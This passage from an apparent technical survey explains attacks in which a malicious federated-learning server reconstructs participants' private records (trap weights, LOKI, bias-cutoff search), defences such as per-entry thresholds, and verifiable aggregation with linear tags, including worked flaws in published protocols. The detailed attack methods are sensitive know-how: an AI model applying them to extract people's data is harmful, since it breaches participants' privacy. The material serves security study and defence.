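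The server can reduce the remaining noise further by grouping similar copies of an image and averaging them. With trap weights, the same image may appear in many units, up to 70 times in a layer of 1,000, and each copy carries different noise. The server can also exploit the clipping step, which limits the length of a whole layer's gradient but not how that length is spread over the units. It adds an invented class to the classifier and connects it to only a few units, which concentrates the gradient there. Those units then stand out above the noise, while the rest return almost nothing but noise.

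In one test, the round had 50 participants with 20 photographs each, and Boenisch and colleagues varied how many of them were honest.

| Honest participants, including the target | Share of the target's records recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% |
| 2 | 80.0% |
| 5 | 63.3% |
| 10 | 40.0% |
| 20 | 25.0% |
| 30 | 13.3% |
| 40 | 0% |

(The paper's text gives 95% for the first row.) At full strength, the attack assumes that everyone but the target works for the server, which breaks the conditions of every secure aggregation protocol, as Boenisch and colleagues acknowledge. The middle of the table is more worrying, because it suggests that collusion within the permitted limit may be enough to recover some of the target's records. With 50 participants and up to 16 colluding, the 2017 protocol guarantees only that a sum contains at least 18 honest updates, and the server in this test still recovered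 a quarter of the target's records with 20 honest updates.

Their main demonstration also used little noise. With 100 participants, the total noise had a standard deviation of a tenth of the clipping bound, so a participant's update would have had a weak privacy guarantee even if all 100 had added their shares. Some of the recovered photographs were recognisable, while others were blends of several images or mostly noise.

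### Layers that sort records into slots

Fowl and others (2021) proposed a layer that separates records more reliably than trap weights. *LOKI* (Zhao, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains how it works. The server inserts a fully connected layer at the start of the network. Every unit computes the average of the record's entries, which for an image is its brightness, and switches on only if that average is above the unit's cutoff. The server gives each unit a different cutoff by setting its bias.

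Of the two patients whose records mixed in the first section, the first has the record (0.2, 0.7), with an average of 0.45 and a slope of −3. The second has the record (0.9, 0.1), with an average of 0.5 and a slope of −1. A unit with a cutoff of 0.4 responds to both, and the participant sends the averaged gradients (−0.75, −1.1) for its weights and −2 for its bias. A unit with a cutoff of 0.48 responds only to the second patient, and its gradients are (−0.45, −0.05) and −0.5. Subtracting the second unit's gradients from the first's leaves (−0.3, −1.05) for the weights and −1.5 for the bias. Dividing the weight values by the bias value gives (0.2, 0.7), the first patient's record. The same division on the second unit's gradients gives the second patient's record.

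The subtraction works only if a record has the same slope at every unit it switches on. The server ensures this by connecting all the units to the next layer with identical weights. It must also place the cutoffs so that few records fall between any two adjacent cutoffs, which in the original attack required knowing roughly how the averages are distributed.

When each participant sends one gradient, the server can handle more participants by adding units. This stops working under federated averaging because closely spaced cutoffs require very large weights, and rounding then erases the small changes from training. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the original method recovered 7.57% of images with 15 participants and 0.95% with 30.

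LOKI gives each participant its own place in the sum. The server puts a convolutional layer in front of the sorting layer. This layer applies small filters to an image and produces one output channel per filter. Participant 1's filters copy its images into one set of channels and leave all others empty, participant 2's filters use the next set, and so on. Weights attached to an empty channel receive no gradient, so three participants return updates of the form (a, 0, 0), (0, b, 0) and (0, 0, c), and their exact sum is (a, b, c). Even with secure aggregation, the server can read each participant's update from this sum and tell from its position whose it is.

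The biases of the sorting layer still mix across participants, so the server cannot use them for the division. Instead, it scales each recovered image so that its brightest pixel has the value 1. The result may be a little too bright but is otherwise accurate.

Zhao and colleagues tested LOKI with 100 participants, each training on 64 images for five passes in batches of eight. In one round of each test, the server recovered 82.66% of the 6,400 images when they were small photographs from CIFAR-100, 81.28% when they were small photographs from Tiny ImageNet, and 76.67% when they were handwritten digits. The original sorting layer, even combined with model inconsistency, recovered less than 1%. An image counted as recovered if it was alone in its slot and reasonably similar to the original. The server does not need to know the distribution of brightness in advance, because it can adjust the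 cutoffs after each round. On medical images, where participants' data differed a lot, one round of adjustment increased the number of recovered images by up to 62%.

LOKI also works when every client gets the same model, so binding the masks to the model does not stop it. The server then recovers a slightly smaller share of the images and no longer learns who owns each one.

For 100 participants with 64 images each, the layers inserted by Fowl's method add about 157 million parameters, and LOKI's add about half as many. Models for phones typically have only a few million, according to Suimon and colleagues. About 98% of LOKI's added parameters are zero, so they compress well, but a participant that counted parameters would notice the increase.

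### Searching for the cutoffs

Diana and colleagues removed the need to know anything about the data in advance except its range. A unit's cutoff is a hyperplane, a flat surface separating the records that switch the unit on from those that do not. Changing the unit's bias moves this surface without tilting it. The server picks one random direction for the whole layer and spreads the units' cutoffs along it. If two neighbouring units return the same mix of records, no record lies between their cutoffs. If the mixes differ, at least one record does, and the server places more cutoffs in that gap in the next round. It repeats this until each gap holds a single record, then recovers the records one after another by subtraction.

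The subtraction works across rounds only if a record's slope stays the same as the cutoffs move. The server therefore gives the last layer very large, equal biases, so that the model assigns almost the same probability to every class for any input. Each record's slope then depends only on its class and on weights the server keeps fixed.

With a first layer of 1,000 units, the server recovered every photograph at ordinary resolution (224 × 224 pixels) within 10 rounds, at every batch size tested. On a table of smartphone motion measurements with 561 entries per record, it recovered 99.98% of a batch of 4,096 records after 50 rounds, compared with 2.2% for trap weights. Large tables are therefore no longer safe just because older attacks struggle with them.

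The experiments had one participant, which computed a single gradient over its whole dataset each round. Diana and colleagues argue that secure aggregation would not help, because the sum of all the gradients behaves like the gradient of one large dataset. They say that with enough rounds the server could recover all the data, though not whose it was. They do not test this in their main experiments. Attacking the sum would require the same participants to return with the same data every round, and the search would be disrupted if participants took several local steps per round.

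Phones that take part once do not meet those conditions, but hospitals may. A hospital could also detect the attack by keeping the models it receives and comparing two of them. During the search, the server sends models that differ only in the biases of one layer, whereas honest training changes nearly all the weights.

### A threshold for every entry

Requiring a minimum number of updates in the sum does not protect a position where only one update is non-zero. Suimon and colleagues therefore apply a minimum to each position separately. The server learns the total at a position only if at least t honest participants have a non-zero value there. In the three-vector example, with t = 2, it would learn nothing.

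Their protocol extends Flamingo and gives its committee of decryptors a further task:

1. Each participant sets very small entries of its update to zero and lists the positions of the rest.
2. It adds an extra mask, which it shares with the decryptors, at the listed positions only.
3. The server passes the lists to the decryptors, who count how many participants have a value at each position.
4. The decryptors release the total of the extra masks only for positions that reach the threshold.

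If the server forges a list to raise a count, the decryptors include a mask that nobody added, and the result is useless. Colluding participants could also inflate the count, so the decryptors add the number of possible colluders to the threshold. With 100 participants, up to 10 of them colluding and t = 10, they require a count of 20. If the server fills most of the round with its own devices, the colluders outnumber any such allowance.

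With 256 participants and 10% of a 5-million-entry update protected, the extra work took 1.6 seconds for a participant and 6 seconds for the server. Participants sent and received 1.21 times as much data as in Flamingo. Inserted layers may require protecting more of the update, and with 40% protected, a participant's computing time was up to 6.4 times Flamingo's.

The threshold may also discard useful information. In a test on handwritten digits with 100 participants, accuracy fell by at most 0.01 when everyone had a similar mix of digits. When each participant had only two different digits, it fell by up to 0.05 at thresholds of 20 and 30. Participants with unusual data, such as the only hospital that treats a rare disease, would lose the most, because few others have non-zero values in the same places.

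The defence stops model inconsistency and the version of LOKI that gives each participant its own channels. Suimon and colleagues say it does not cover attempts to learn properties of the data, and it shows the server which entries of each participant's update are non-zero. It also does not appear to stop attacks that subtract one unit from another. For example, if the decryptors require at least 10 contributors, the records of 12 participants might switch on one unit and those of 11 of them the next. Both totals pass the threshold, and their difference is the twelfth participant's contribution. Suimon and colleagues measured the overhead and accuracy of their protocol but did not run attacks against it.

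### Inspecting the model before training

A participant could also examine the model it receives and refuse to train on a suspicious one. All-zero weights, an unexpected layer or identical connections are easy to look for. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning*, describe a more general test, D-SNR, by Garov and others. The participant computes the gradient of each of its records and skips the round if one of them dominates the batch average. According to Gong and colleagues, this detects model inconsistency and fishing.

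Researchers disagree about how much such tests would catch. Gong and colleagues rate eight of nine earlier attacks as easy to detect, including trap weights, Fowl's sorting layer and LOKI. The exception is SEER, also by Garov and others, in which the server trains the shared model together with a secret decoder, so that no weight looks unusual. It recovers only one image from a batch of 512. Zhao and colleagues consider LOKI hard to identify, because many ordinary image models already have a convolutional layer followed by fully connected ones, and the server can use those instead of inserting its own. They add that phones have little spare computing power for checks.

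Boenisch and colleagues argue that a phone cannot reliably tell altered weights from trained ones, because participants do not know each other's data, training involves chance, and a phone sees the model only occasionally. In their attack, the server also misbehaves in only a few rounds, so someone who inspects the model at other times would find nothing. Suimon and colleagues add that some systems send each participant only part of the model, and participants cannot inspect the rest.

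The two sides are partly answering different questions. An expert who has the right model would probably notice most of these attacks, especially those that add millions of parameters. But on a phone, the server's operator usually also writes the app that trains the model, and the phone's owner sees neither the model nor the training code. Hospitals are better placed to detect attacks because they have technical staff and can insist on running their own software.

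Whether the attacks are realistic is just as contested. The experiments described here ran on public datasets, not on real users' updates. Boenisch and colleagues point to a study in which Google researchers added 189 of their own devices to the training of Google's phone keyboard. That shows an operator can add devices to a live system, though the researchers used them to manipulate the model, not to read anyone's data. Boenisch and colleagues also note that two or three employees can generally approve a change to a company's code, so a few insiders could carry out an attack without the company's knowledge.

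Gong and colleagues' own attack adds a few lines to the training program, which train a second, secret model that shares its parameters with the real one and memorises the participant's images. It does this without altering the model's structure or setting conspicuous weights by hand. It recovered nearly 512 small photographs per attack, and five detection methods failed to detect it. An operator that can change the training program hardly needs this attack, since it could leave out the masks instead. The attack is more useful to an outsider who tampers with a software library that the operator trusts, so checking the model is not enough unless somebody also checks the code.

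Noise is the one defence that does not depend on recognising an attack, provided each participant adds enough to protect itself without the others. Diana and colleagues know of no other robust defence against their method, and Boenisch and colleagues advise people to add noise or to take part only if they trust the server. However, in a test with one participant, LOKI stopped recovering images only once the noise in each parameter had a standard deviation of 5, which Zhao and colleagues say would destroy the model's accuracy. They calculate that 10,000 participants could produce the same total by each adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, but then each participant again relies on the others to add their share.

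## What it means to verify an aggregate

In the 2017 protocol, participants cannot tell whether the server has announced the correct sum, 18, or an incorrect one, 25. Verifiable aggregation requires the server to send its result with evidence that others can use to check it. The idea comes from verifiable computation, a field of cryptography about how to rely on answers from computers one does not control.

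### Checking a result without redoing the work

In *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing*, Gennaro, Gentry and Parno (2009) considered a weak computer, the verifier, that hands a computation to a stronger one, the prover. The prover returns the result with a proof, and the verifier tests the proof and accepts or rejects the result.

A proof system must be both complete and sound. It is complete if the verifier almost always accepts a correct result from an honest prover. It is sound if no efficient program can make the verifier accept a wrong result, except with negligible probability. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, because a verifier that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound.

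The test must also take much less work than the computation, or the verifier might as well do the computation itself. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes dozens of attempts, but checking the answer, 83 and 97, takes one multiplication. According to Parno's summary of *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing*, the checking time depends on the length of the answer and not on the amount of work behind it. The verifier must first do a one-off preparation, though, which takes longer for larger computations. *Improved Delegation of Computation using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Chung, Kalai and Vadhan, 2010), which aims to improve the scheme, puts the verifier's time for each question after the preparation at a power of the logarithm of the computation's running time, so doubling the running time barely lengthens the check.

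Aggregation is only addition, so a phone could do the computation. But with 1,000 participants and updates of a million four-byte entries each, the phone would have to download 4 gigabytes every round, and it would see everyone's updates. In the 2009 setting the verifier knew the input and hid it from the prover, whereas a participant in federated learning has to check a sum that includes other participants' updates, which it must not see.

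Kairouz and colleagues define verifiability in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* as the ability to prove to others that one has carried out the desired behaviour faithfully, without revealing the private data involved. They call it orthogonal to privacy techniques such as secure aggregation and differential privacy, so a system can have either without the other. Zhang and Yu widened the definition to cover systems without a central server, but their wording omits the condition about private data, so a server that published every update for anyone to add up would count as verifiable.

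### Fixing the inputs first

A proof of correct addition does not verify the aggregate if the server can choose afterwards which numbers it claims to have added. Suppose participants 1, 2 and 3 send 5, 9 and 4, and the server wants to announce 25. It can claim that participant 3 sent 11 and correctly prove that 5 + 9 + 11 = 25.

Participants prevent this by publishing commitments to their updates before the server forms the sum. Participant 3's commitment fixes its update at 4. The server then has to prove that its result is the sum of the committed updates, which it can do without opening the commitments.

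In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026), participants post signed commitments on a bulletin board, a shared record that people can add to but not edit. The inputs for each round are all the validly signed commitments on the board by that round's deadline, and whoever checks the server's proof also checks that it covers every one of them. If the server leaves out, replaces or adds an update, the proof fails.

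The signatures also cover the round number. Otherwise the server could submit the sum and proof from an earlier round, and the proof would still be valid. *NFSA* puts the round number into its verification tags for the same reason.

The server must not know the test before it returns its result. Many schemes check the sum with a random vector that the participants share and keep secret from the server, and a server that learns the vector beforehand can construct a false sum that passes. Liao, Li and Wang (2026), in *EIFL*, remove the need for secrecy by having participants generate the vector from a hash of the result the server returned. The server can then compute the vector too, but only after it can no longer change its answer.

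### Why a server would return a wrong sum

An operator that pays for computing time might send out the previous aggregate again instead of computing a new one. This saves little in plain federated learning, because addition takes little computation, but it saves more with secure aggregation, where removing the masks after many dropouts can take the server minutes.

A malicious server may also try to plant a backdoor, which makes the model give a chosen answer to inputs with some unusual feature. A loan model could approve every application that contains a certain odd job title. This is easier for the server than for a participant, because averaging 1,000 updates shrinks a participant's change to a thousandth of its size, while the server can add its full change to the result. Testing the finished model may not reveal the backdoor. *SoK: Verifiable Integrity Claims for Privacy-Preserving Federated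 Learning* (Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 proof by Goldwasser and others that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. Participants therefore need evidence about how the server computed the model.

A server may also steer the model towards unfair outcomes or disregard certain participants, as Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators*. If three banks train a fraud detector on a server that one of them owns, the owner could leave out a rival's updates, and the model would miss the kinds of fraud that only the rival's customers suffer. Zhang and Yu note that the server may also assess how much each participant contributed and distribute the payments, which gives it a financial reason to cheat.

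A wrong sum can also expose private data. Zhou (2026), in *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning*, lists extracting information, saving resources and planting backdoors as reasons a server might return one. To extract information, the server presents a model with trap weights as the result of the last round, and the participants' next updates then reveal individual records. *λ-SecAgg* (2023) describes a server that falsifies the sum only to disrupt training and learns nothing about any participant.

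### Three claims about the server's work

Rizzini and colleagues treat a training run as a permanent record with four kinds of entry for each round: who submitted an update, whom the server admitted, what aggregate it computed and which model came out. They separate three claims that a server should be able to support:

1. The server admitted exactly the submissions that the stated rule admits.
2. It combined exactly those updates by the stated rule and applied the result to the previous model as specified.
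3. It showed everyone the same result, which they call non-equivocation.

Each can fail while the other two hold. Suppose the rule allows the server to close a round once two updates have arrived, but requires it to count every update that has arrived by then.

| What fails | What the server does | Announced sum |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | All three updates arrive before it closes the round, but it leaves out participant 3's | 14 to everyone |
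| Combination | It admits all three updates and adds 7 to the total | 25 to everyone |
| Same result | Participant 3's update arrives last. The server prepares one record that closes the round just before it and one that closes just after | 14 to participant 1, 18 to participant 2 |

In the first case, 14 is the correct sum of 5 and 9, so a proof of addition passes, and only participant 3 has reason to suspect anything. In the last case, each record follows the rule and contains a correct sum, so participants can catch the server only by comparing records. If participants 1 and 2 compare theirs, they also learn participant 3's value, because 18 − 14 = 4. Otherwise, they start the next round from different models, which is the condition that model inconsistency attacks exploit.

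*Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* gives a similar list of what secure aggregation does not prevent. The server may still omit updates, return an incorrect aggregate, manipulate the list of active participants or send them inconsistent messages.

A proof of combination supports the admission claim only if it repeats the admission test on every input. To support the third claim, non-equivocation (showing everyone the same result), the server can write a hash of each new model into a shared log, and participants refuse any model that does not match the hash. Rizzini and colleagues surveyed 13 systems that rely on zero-knowledge proofs or attested hardware. By their count, ten support the combination claim, but only two support admission and three support non-equivocation. Computing time does not seem to explain the difference. One of the systems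 trained the language model GPT-2 with four participants, and the evidence for a round took 5.0 seconds for combination, 1.5 seconds for admission and 2.9 seconds for non-equivocation.

All three claims can be true of a round that protects nobody, because the server may have invented every participant but one. Rizzini and colleagues say that none of the surveyed systems fully resolves this problem. The claim about admission helps only if someone outside the protocol vouches that the participants are real.

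### Who can check

In some schemes only the participants can check the result. Rizzini and colleagues give the early system VerifyNet as an example. Its test needs secret values that a trusted authority hands out at the start, so a regulator without them cannot verify the result, even with the full record.

Other schemes rely on a designated auditor. The system that trained GPT-2 produces signed statements, which an auditor uses to reconstruct which step's output went into which and to look for missing contributions or a skipped noise step. Special processors produce this evidence, so the auditor must trust their manufacturer, and everyone else must trust the auditor.

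Finally, a scheme can let anyone check the aggregate. In Lesaignoux and colleagues' scheme, a bulletin board holds everything a verifier needs without revealing any individual update. To limit sabotage by participants, the server discards updates that point in a very different direction from the rest before it averages them. The proof shows that the server applied this filter correctly but hides which updates it rejected and how many, since saboteurs could use that information to just barely avoid rejection. As a result, an honest hospital with unusual patients never finds out if the filter rejected its update.

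Zhang and Yu name others with an interest in checking, including government agencies, insurers and civil society groups. End users have an interest too. A user whose phone holds the finished model could compare its hash with the last entry in a public log to confirm that it is the model the recorded training produced. This check isn't possible for users who only receive the model's answers from a company's computer, because they have no copy of the model to hash.

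The timing of the check also matters. Participants can check each round before they continue, while an auditor usually checks after training has finished.

### Does checking make a malicious server honest?

Verification might protect privacy indirectly, by the following argument:

1. A malicious server does harm by departing from the protocol.
2. Verification exposes departures.
3. A server that expects exposure will not depart.
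4. A verified server therefore behaves like an honest-but-curious one, and protection against honest-but-curious servers is enough.

Rizzini and colleagues support part of this. They warn that undetected deviations can undermine confidentiality, and they compare this to encryption, where secrecy is much weaker if an attacker can tamper with the messages. The comparison fits, because a server that sends out manipulated models does learn more than one that only watches. But every step of the argument needs conditions that many verifiable schemes do not meet.

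### The model that the server sends out

A check that covers only the sum misses attacks in which the sum is correct but the model is harmful. Under the second of the three claims, each new model must also be the previous one plus the verified aggregate, so the server can't choose the weights. Liao and colleagues go further by having the participants compute the new model themselves, while the server adds up masked updates but can't remove the last layer of protection. A phone that joins for a single round has no previous model, but it can compare the model it receives with the shared log.

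The first model needs separate treatment because it has no predecessor. Zhou points out that the server often chooses this model, and that a backdoor planted at the start can survive until training ends. For a pre-trained model, Zhou suggests downloading it from a trusted public source. For random starting weights, two servers each send the participants a random seed, and the participants generate the weights from both seeds. Neither server can steer the result as long as the two do not collude.

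A server can also do harm by following its specification. If the specification includes a layer that sorts records into separate slots, as in the LOKI attack, the server passes every check and still reads the records. Someone has to inspect the specification, and a hospital is much better able to do that than a phone owner.

### Checks that come after the sum is out

In many schemes the server learns the sum first and proves it afterwards. If the proof fails, participants can refuse the new model, which is enough to protect against a backdoor. But the server still knows the sum, and if it had arranged for the sum to expose one participant, refusing the model does not undo the exposure.

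A system can let participants verify the aggregate before anyone decrypts it. In V-FLEX, one of the systems that Rizzini and colleagues describe, participants encrypt their updates so that decrypting them requires cooperation. The server adds up the encrypted updates, and the participants test the encrypted total before decrypting it. If the server substituted one hospital's update for the total, the test would fail and nobody would decrypt the result. The verifiers in Willow serve the same purpose.

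A check made after a round ends can still protect the next one. In zkFL, participants confirm that a hash of the last aggregate has appeared on a public blockchain before they start training again. If the server falsifies the round 5 aggregate to plant trap weights, participants who check it never train on that model, so the weights can't expose their data in round 6.

### Colluding participants

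A proof of correct addition shows only that the server added up what the participants submitted, so a server with an accomplice among them does not have to falsify anything. Suppose 100 participants train a model, and the server is trying to move one bias from 0.3 to about −1. The accomplice submits a change of −130. If the other 99 submit changes of about 0.01, the average is (−130 + 0.99) / 100 = −1.29, and the new bias is −0.99. Trap weights are largely random, so −0.99 is probably close enough. The commitments are valid, the sum is correct and everyone sees the same model.

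Zhou calls verification infeasible when the server colludes with participants to forge a model, and Liao and colleagues assume there are no such participants. Both exclusions are understandable, because even a trusted party that added up the updates would accept an absurd one. But the argument then depends on the server having no accomplices, and a malicious server could easily create some by registering a few devices of its own.

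The best defense is to limit the updates. If every participant has to prove that each entry lies between −1 and 1, the accomplice can move the average by at most 0.01 per round. ACORN produces such proofs without revealing the updates. According to Rizzini and colleagues, the proofs took each participant 3.9 seconds for a small classifier of handwritten digits and 226 seconds for a text model. The accomplice could still push the average in the same direction over many rounds.

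### After a failed check

Exposure deters a server only if somebody runs the check. Bottoni and colleagues make the check optional for participants, which can still work if everyone receives the same result. If 1,000 phones each check independently with a probability of 1%, a false result goes undetected with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. But if the server can send the false result to a single phone, it goes undetected 99% of the time. A few participants who check can therefore protect the others only if the system also prevents equivocation, in which the server sends different results to different participants.

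Someone also has to act when verification fails. Under *λ-SecAgg*, participants who find a wrong result conclude that the server has deviated and stop. Stopping hurts an operator that wants a working model, but not an intruder who wanted one patient's record and already has it. Participants may also be unable to prove the failure to others. A hospital that holds the secret for the test could have made up the evidence, so its complaint would carry little weight in court, whereas a judge could examine a failed public proof. Such publicly checkable evidence would deter Aumann and Lindell's covert adversary, which cheats only if it might get away with it.

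The server may not be at fault when the test fails. In schemes where participants supply the values for the test, a participant can make an honest server's sum fail by sending a value that does not match its update. Lesaignoux and colleagues let the server publicly open a malformed commitment to show who caused the failure.

### What no check can show

A server can depart from the protocol in ways that leave no trace in any record, for instance by copying messages to another company. A proof that the sum is right does not show that the server did nothing else with the updates.

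Even if the proof is valid, an honest-but-curious server still reads everything it receives. *PRoVeFL* lists the privacy of updates, robustness against malicious participants and verifiability as separate properties, and calls achieving all three at once a significant challenge. Several designs give up privacy from the server. In zkFL, each participant sends the server its plain update and the randomness behind its commitment, because the server needs both to build the proof. Lesaignoux and colleagues do the same and say that protecting updates from the server was beyond the scope of their article. Any outsider can use their bulletin board to verify that the server followed the rules in handling a hospital's update, but the server's operator can still try to reconstruct patient records from that update.

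## Checking the sum with secret linear tags

The checks on a server's sum with the least overhead rely on a secret that the participants share and the server does not have. Each participant uses the secret to compress its update into a single number, called a tag. The sum of the tags equals the tag of the summed updates, so the participants can compare the total of their tags with the tag of the sum the server announces.

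### One number per update

The secret is a vector k with as many entries as an update. A participant multiplies each entry of its update w by the matching entry of k and adds the products, modulo a prime number p. The result is the inner product of w and k:

⟨w, k⟩ = w₁k₁ + w₂k₂ + … + w_d k_d (mod p)

Suppose p = 101 and k = (7, 30), and three participants hold updates with two entries each.

| Participant | Update | Calculation | Tag |
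|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 5) | 3 × 7 + 5 × 30 = 171 | 70 |
| 2 | (4, 1) | 4 × 7 + 1 × 30 = 58 | 58 |
| 3 | (2, 6) | 2 × 7 + 6 × 30 = 194 | 93 |

The tags add up to 221, which is 19 modulo 101. The server announces the sum (9, 12), and each participant computes 9 × 7 + 12 × 30 = 423, which is also 19 modulo 101. A correct sum always passes, because adding the updates and then multiplying by k gives the same result as multiplying first and then adding. If the server announces (9, 13) instead, the participants get 453, which is 49 modulo 101, and reject it.

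Any false sum equals the true sum plus some error e, so its tag is 19 plus ⟨e, k⟩. It passes only if ⟨e, k⟩ is zero modulo p. If the server announces (13, 18), the error is (4, 6), and the false sum passes if 4k₁ + 6k₂ is a multiple of 101. For each value of k₂, exactly one of the 101 possible values of k₁ makes that true (for k₂ = 30, it is 56). If the participants chose k at random and the server knows nothing about it, the false sum therefore passes with probability 1/101. By the same argument, the probability is 1/p for any error in an update of any length.

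The modulus has to be prime for this to hold. With a modulus of 100, an error of (50, 0) would pass whenever k₁ is even. Adding 101 to an entry also leaves the tag unchanged, so either the modulus has to be larger than any entry of the sum or the participants have to reject out-of-range entries.

Real schemes use a much larger p. If p is just above 2⁶⁰, a false sum has less than a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of passing, and a tag takes eight bytes however long the update is. Participants can also reduce the chance by computing several tags with independent keys. With p = 101, two keys would cut it to 1 in 10,201.

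### False sums that pass

The bound assumes that the server does not know k and cannot choose the tag total. Without those assumptions, a false sum can pass every time.

| What the server does | Announced sum | Tag total | Tag of the announced sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds correctly | (9, 12) | 19 | 19 |
| Learns k from a participant | (39, 5) | 19 | 19 |
| Doubles the sum and the tag total | (18, 24) | 38 | 38 |
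| Leaves out participant 3 and its tag | (7, 6) | 27 | 27 |

In the second row, the error is (30, −7), and 30 × 7 − 7 × 30 = 0. Anyone who knows k can construct such errors. Every participant needs k to make its tag, so the server could get k from a single participant willing to share it, or by enrolling a device of its own.

A server that supplies both the sum and the tag total can double them without knowing the key and still pass the check, because any multiple of a valid pair is also valid. To prevent this, the tag total must come from another party, or the tags must include an additional secret that the server cannot scale.

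If the server leaves out participant 3, it still adds the other two updates and their tags correctly. Only its claim that the sum covers the whole admitted set is false, so a larger p does not help.

Reusing a key is also risky, because a server that sees the sum and the tag total learns one equation about k per round. If the next round had the sum (5, 2) and the tag total 95, the two equations would have only one solution, (7, 30). For a model with a million parameters, the server would need about a million rounds to find k, but participants can avoid the problem with almost no extra work by generating a new key for each round from a shared seed.

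Tags can also expose the updates. Anyone who knows k and sees participant 1's tag knows that 7x + 30y equals 70 modulo 101. If they also know that both entries are whole numbers from 0 to 9, they can recover the whole update, because the only solution is (3, 5). A real update has too many entries for one equation to determine it, but the tag still confirms an exact guess. Ngo and colleagues had a server use only a noisy sum to decide which of two candidate updates a participant had sent. A server that also had the participant's tag and the key could compute both candidates' tags and see which one matched.

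### Adding a personal mask to each tag

A participant can hide its tag by adding a personal mask, which also prevents doubling. Suppose the three participants use the masks 20, 33 and 61, so that their tags become 90, 91 and 53. Modulo 101, the masks add up to 13 and the masked tags to 32. The participants therefore check that 13 plus the tag of the announced sum equals 32, which is true for (9, 12). To announce (18, 24), the server would have to supply the total 13 + 38 = 51, but it knows neither 13 nor 38.

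This construction is a linear message authentication code (MAC). It uses the same secret key to make and check tags, so anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. When all participants check the sum themselves, the scheme is secure only if none of them helps the server.

In *VerSA*, Hahn, Kim and colleagues (2023) applied linear MACs to federated learning on phones with a single server. They had found that a server could recover most participants' models under an earlier verifiable scheme. Their protocol masks updates the same way as the 2017 protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues. Participants have to agree on keys with each other but do not need a trusted party to set up the check. The server and the participants use only a pseudorandom generator to prove and verify a sum, which made verification orders of magnitude faster than in earlier schemes. The protocol requires participants to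 be honest-but-curious.

Luo, Wang and Yan soon published a two-page comment on VerSA in the same journal, and Zhou cites it when stating that the protocol has known issues. Zhou also reports that another pair of researchers broke VOSA, a verifiable scheme that uses a second party to collect the evidence. Both schemes had already passed peer review, so published security proofs for schemes of this kind deserve some caution.

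A closely related protocol has a flaw that can be reproduced with the numbers above. *Efficient Verifiable Protocol for Privacy Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Eltaras, Sabry and colleagues, 2023) proposes the protocol for organisations such as hospitals and banks. Some organisations contribute no updates and serve as auxiliary nodes, which agree on masks with the participants and later help to unmask the sum. Each participant's tag has the form K + αx, where x is the update, K is the participant's personal mask and α is a secret multiplier that all participants share. Before the updates arrive, the auxiliary nodes give every participant the total of all the personal masks.

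Zarinjouei (2023), in *On the Completeness of Verifiable Secure Aggregation in the Presence of Dropouts*, points out that the check can reject a correct sum if a participant drops out. Suppose participant 3 disappears after the nodes have announced the mask total 13. The server correctly adds the other two updates and gets (7, 6), and the two masked tags add up to 90 + 91 = 181, or 80 modulo 101. The participants compute 13 + 27 = 40 and reject the sum. The difference, 40 − 80, is 61 modulo 101, which is the missing participant's mask.

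The protocol is therefore incomplete in the proof-system sense that it rejects correct results. This happens almost every time someone drops out between the two steps, even though the designers claimed to handle dropouts. These false alarms also weaken the check against cheating, because participants who see correct sums fail whenever a connection breaks will probably start to ignore failures. A malicious server can then announce any sum.

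Zarinjouei repairs the protocol by having the auxiliary nodes wait until the server reports who has uploaded an update. The nodes then compute the mask total for only those participants and send it to them encrypted. In the example, the total would be 53, and the check passes because 53 + 27 = 80. This adds a few encryptions and leaves the masking of the updates unchanged. The nodes still rely on the server's report of who dropped out, so a server that falsely reports participant 3 as missing also passes the check.

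### Two servers that check each other

A second server can supply the tag total, so no single party controls both sides of the comparison. Zhou proposes a protocol with a computation server, which handles the updates, and a verification server, which handles the tags. Either server may be malicious, but the two must not collude. The protocol assumes honest-but-curious participants, who need a registry of keys.

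A round works as follows:

1. Each participant masks its update and sends it to the computation server. Only the verification server can regenerate the mask.
2. The participant also masks its tag and sends it to the verification server. Only the computation server can regenerate that mask.
3. The servers compare lists of the participants they have heard from and use those who appear on both.
4. Each server adds up what it received. The servers then exchange the totals of the masks, which they first cover with further masks that only the other server lacks.
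5. Each participant downloads the protected sum from the computation server and the protected tag total from the verification server. It removes the last masks and checks that the two match.

Participants derive the key k from the round number and a seed, half of which comes from each server. Neither server can compute k alone, and k changes every round. The servers also never see the final sum, because only the participants can remove the last masks.

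Zhou proves that neither server learns anything about an update and that a false sum passes verification with probability at most 1/p. Both theorems assume that the servers do not collude with each other or with any participant. If a server colludes with participants, Zhou no longer guarantees verification but argues that the other participants' updates stay hidden.

That argument does not account for how the servers choose the participants. The protocol tolerates any number of dropouts and sets no minimum for the round. Suppose the computation server lists only participant 1. The verification server then leaves out everybody else, and the "sum" is (3, 5), which is participant 1's update. The computation server cannot read it alone, but any participant can, and an accomplice among them can pass it to the server. The tag total of 70 matches, so the check passes. The verification server could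 refuse a list with one name on it, but the protocol would have to specify how many names are enough. Other protocols have such a threshold for this reason.

The computation server could easily recruit an accomplice. A new participant only has to contact the two servers, and each sends the participant its half of the seed. If the computation server registers a device of its own, it gets the half it was missing and can compute k in every round.

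The check also covers the sum but not the number of participants, which participants get only from the computation server and use to divide the sum. In the example, the correct average is (9, 12) / 3 = (3, 4). If the server reports one participant instead of three, everyone accepts (9, 12) as the average, and the model moves three times as far as it should. The version for weighted averages fixes this. Each participant adds its weight to its update as an extra entry, so the tags also protect the total weight.

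The protocol is fast. Zhou tested it with 1,000 participants, 5% of whom dropped out, and updates of 20,000 entries. A participant needed 18 milliseconds of computation per round, apparently almost all of it for making the tag (8.2 milliseconds) and checking the sum (9.5 milliseconds). The computation server needed 270 milliseconds and the verification server 384. RVFL, an earlier two-server scheme whose tags are as long as the updates, took about 6.2 seconds to make a tag and 5.3 seconds to check one.

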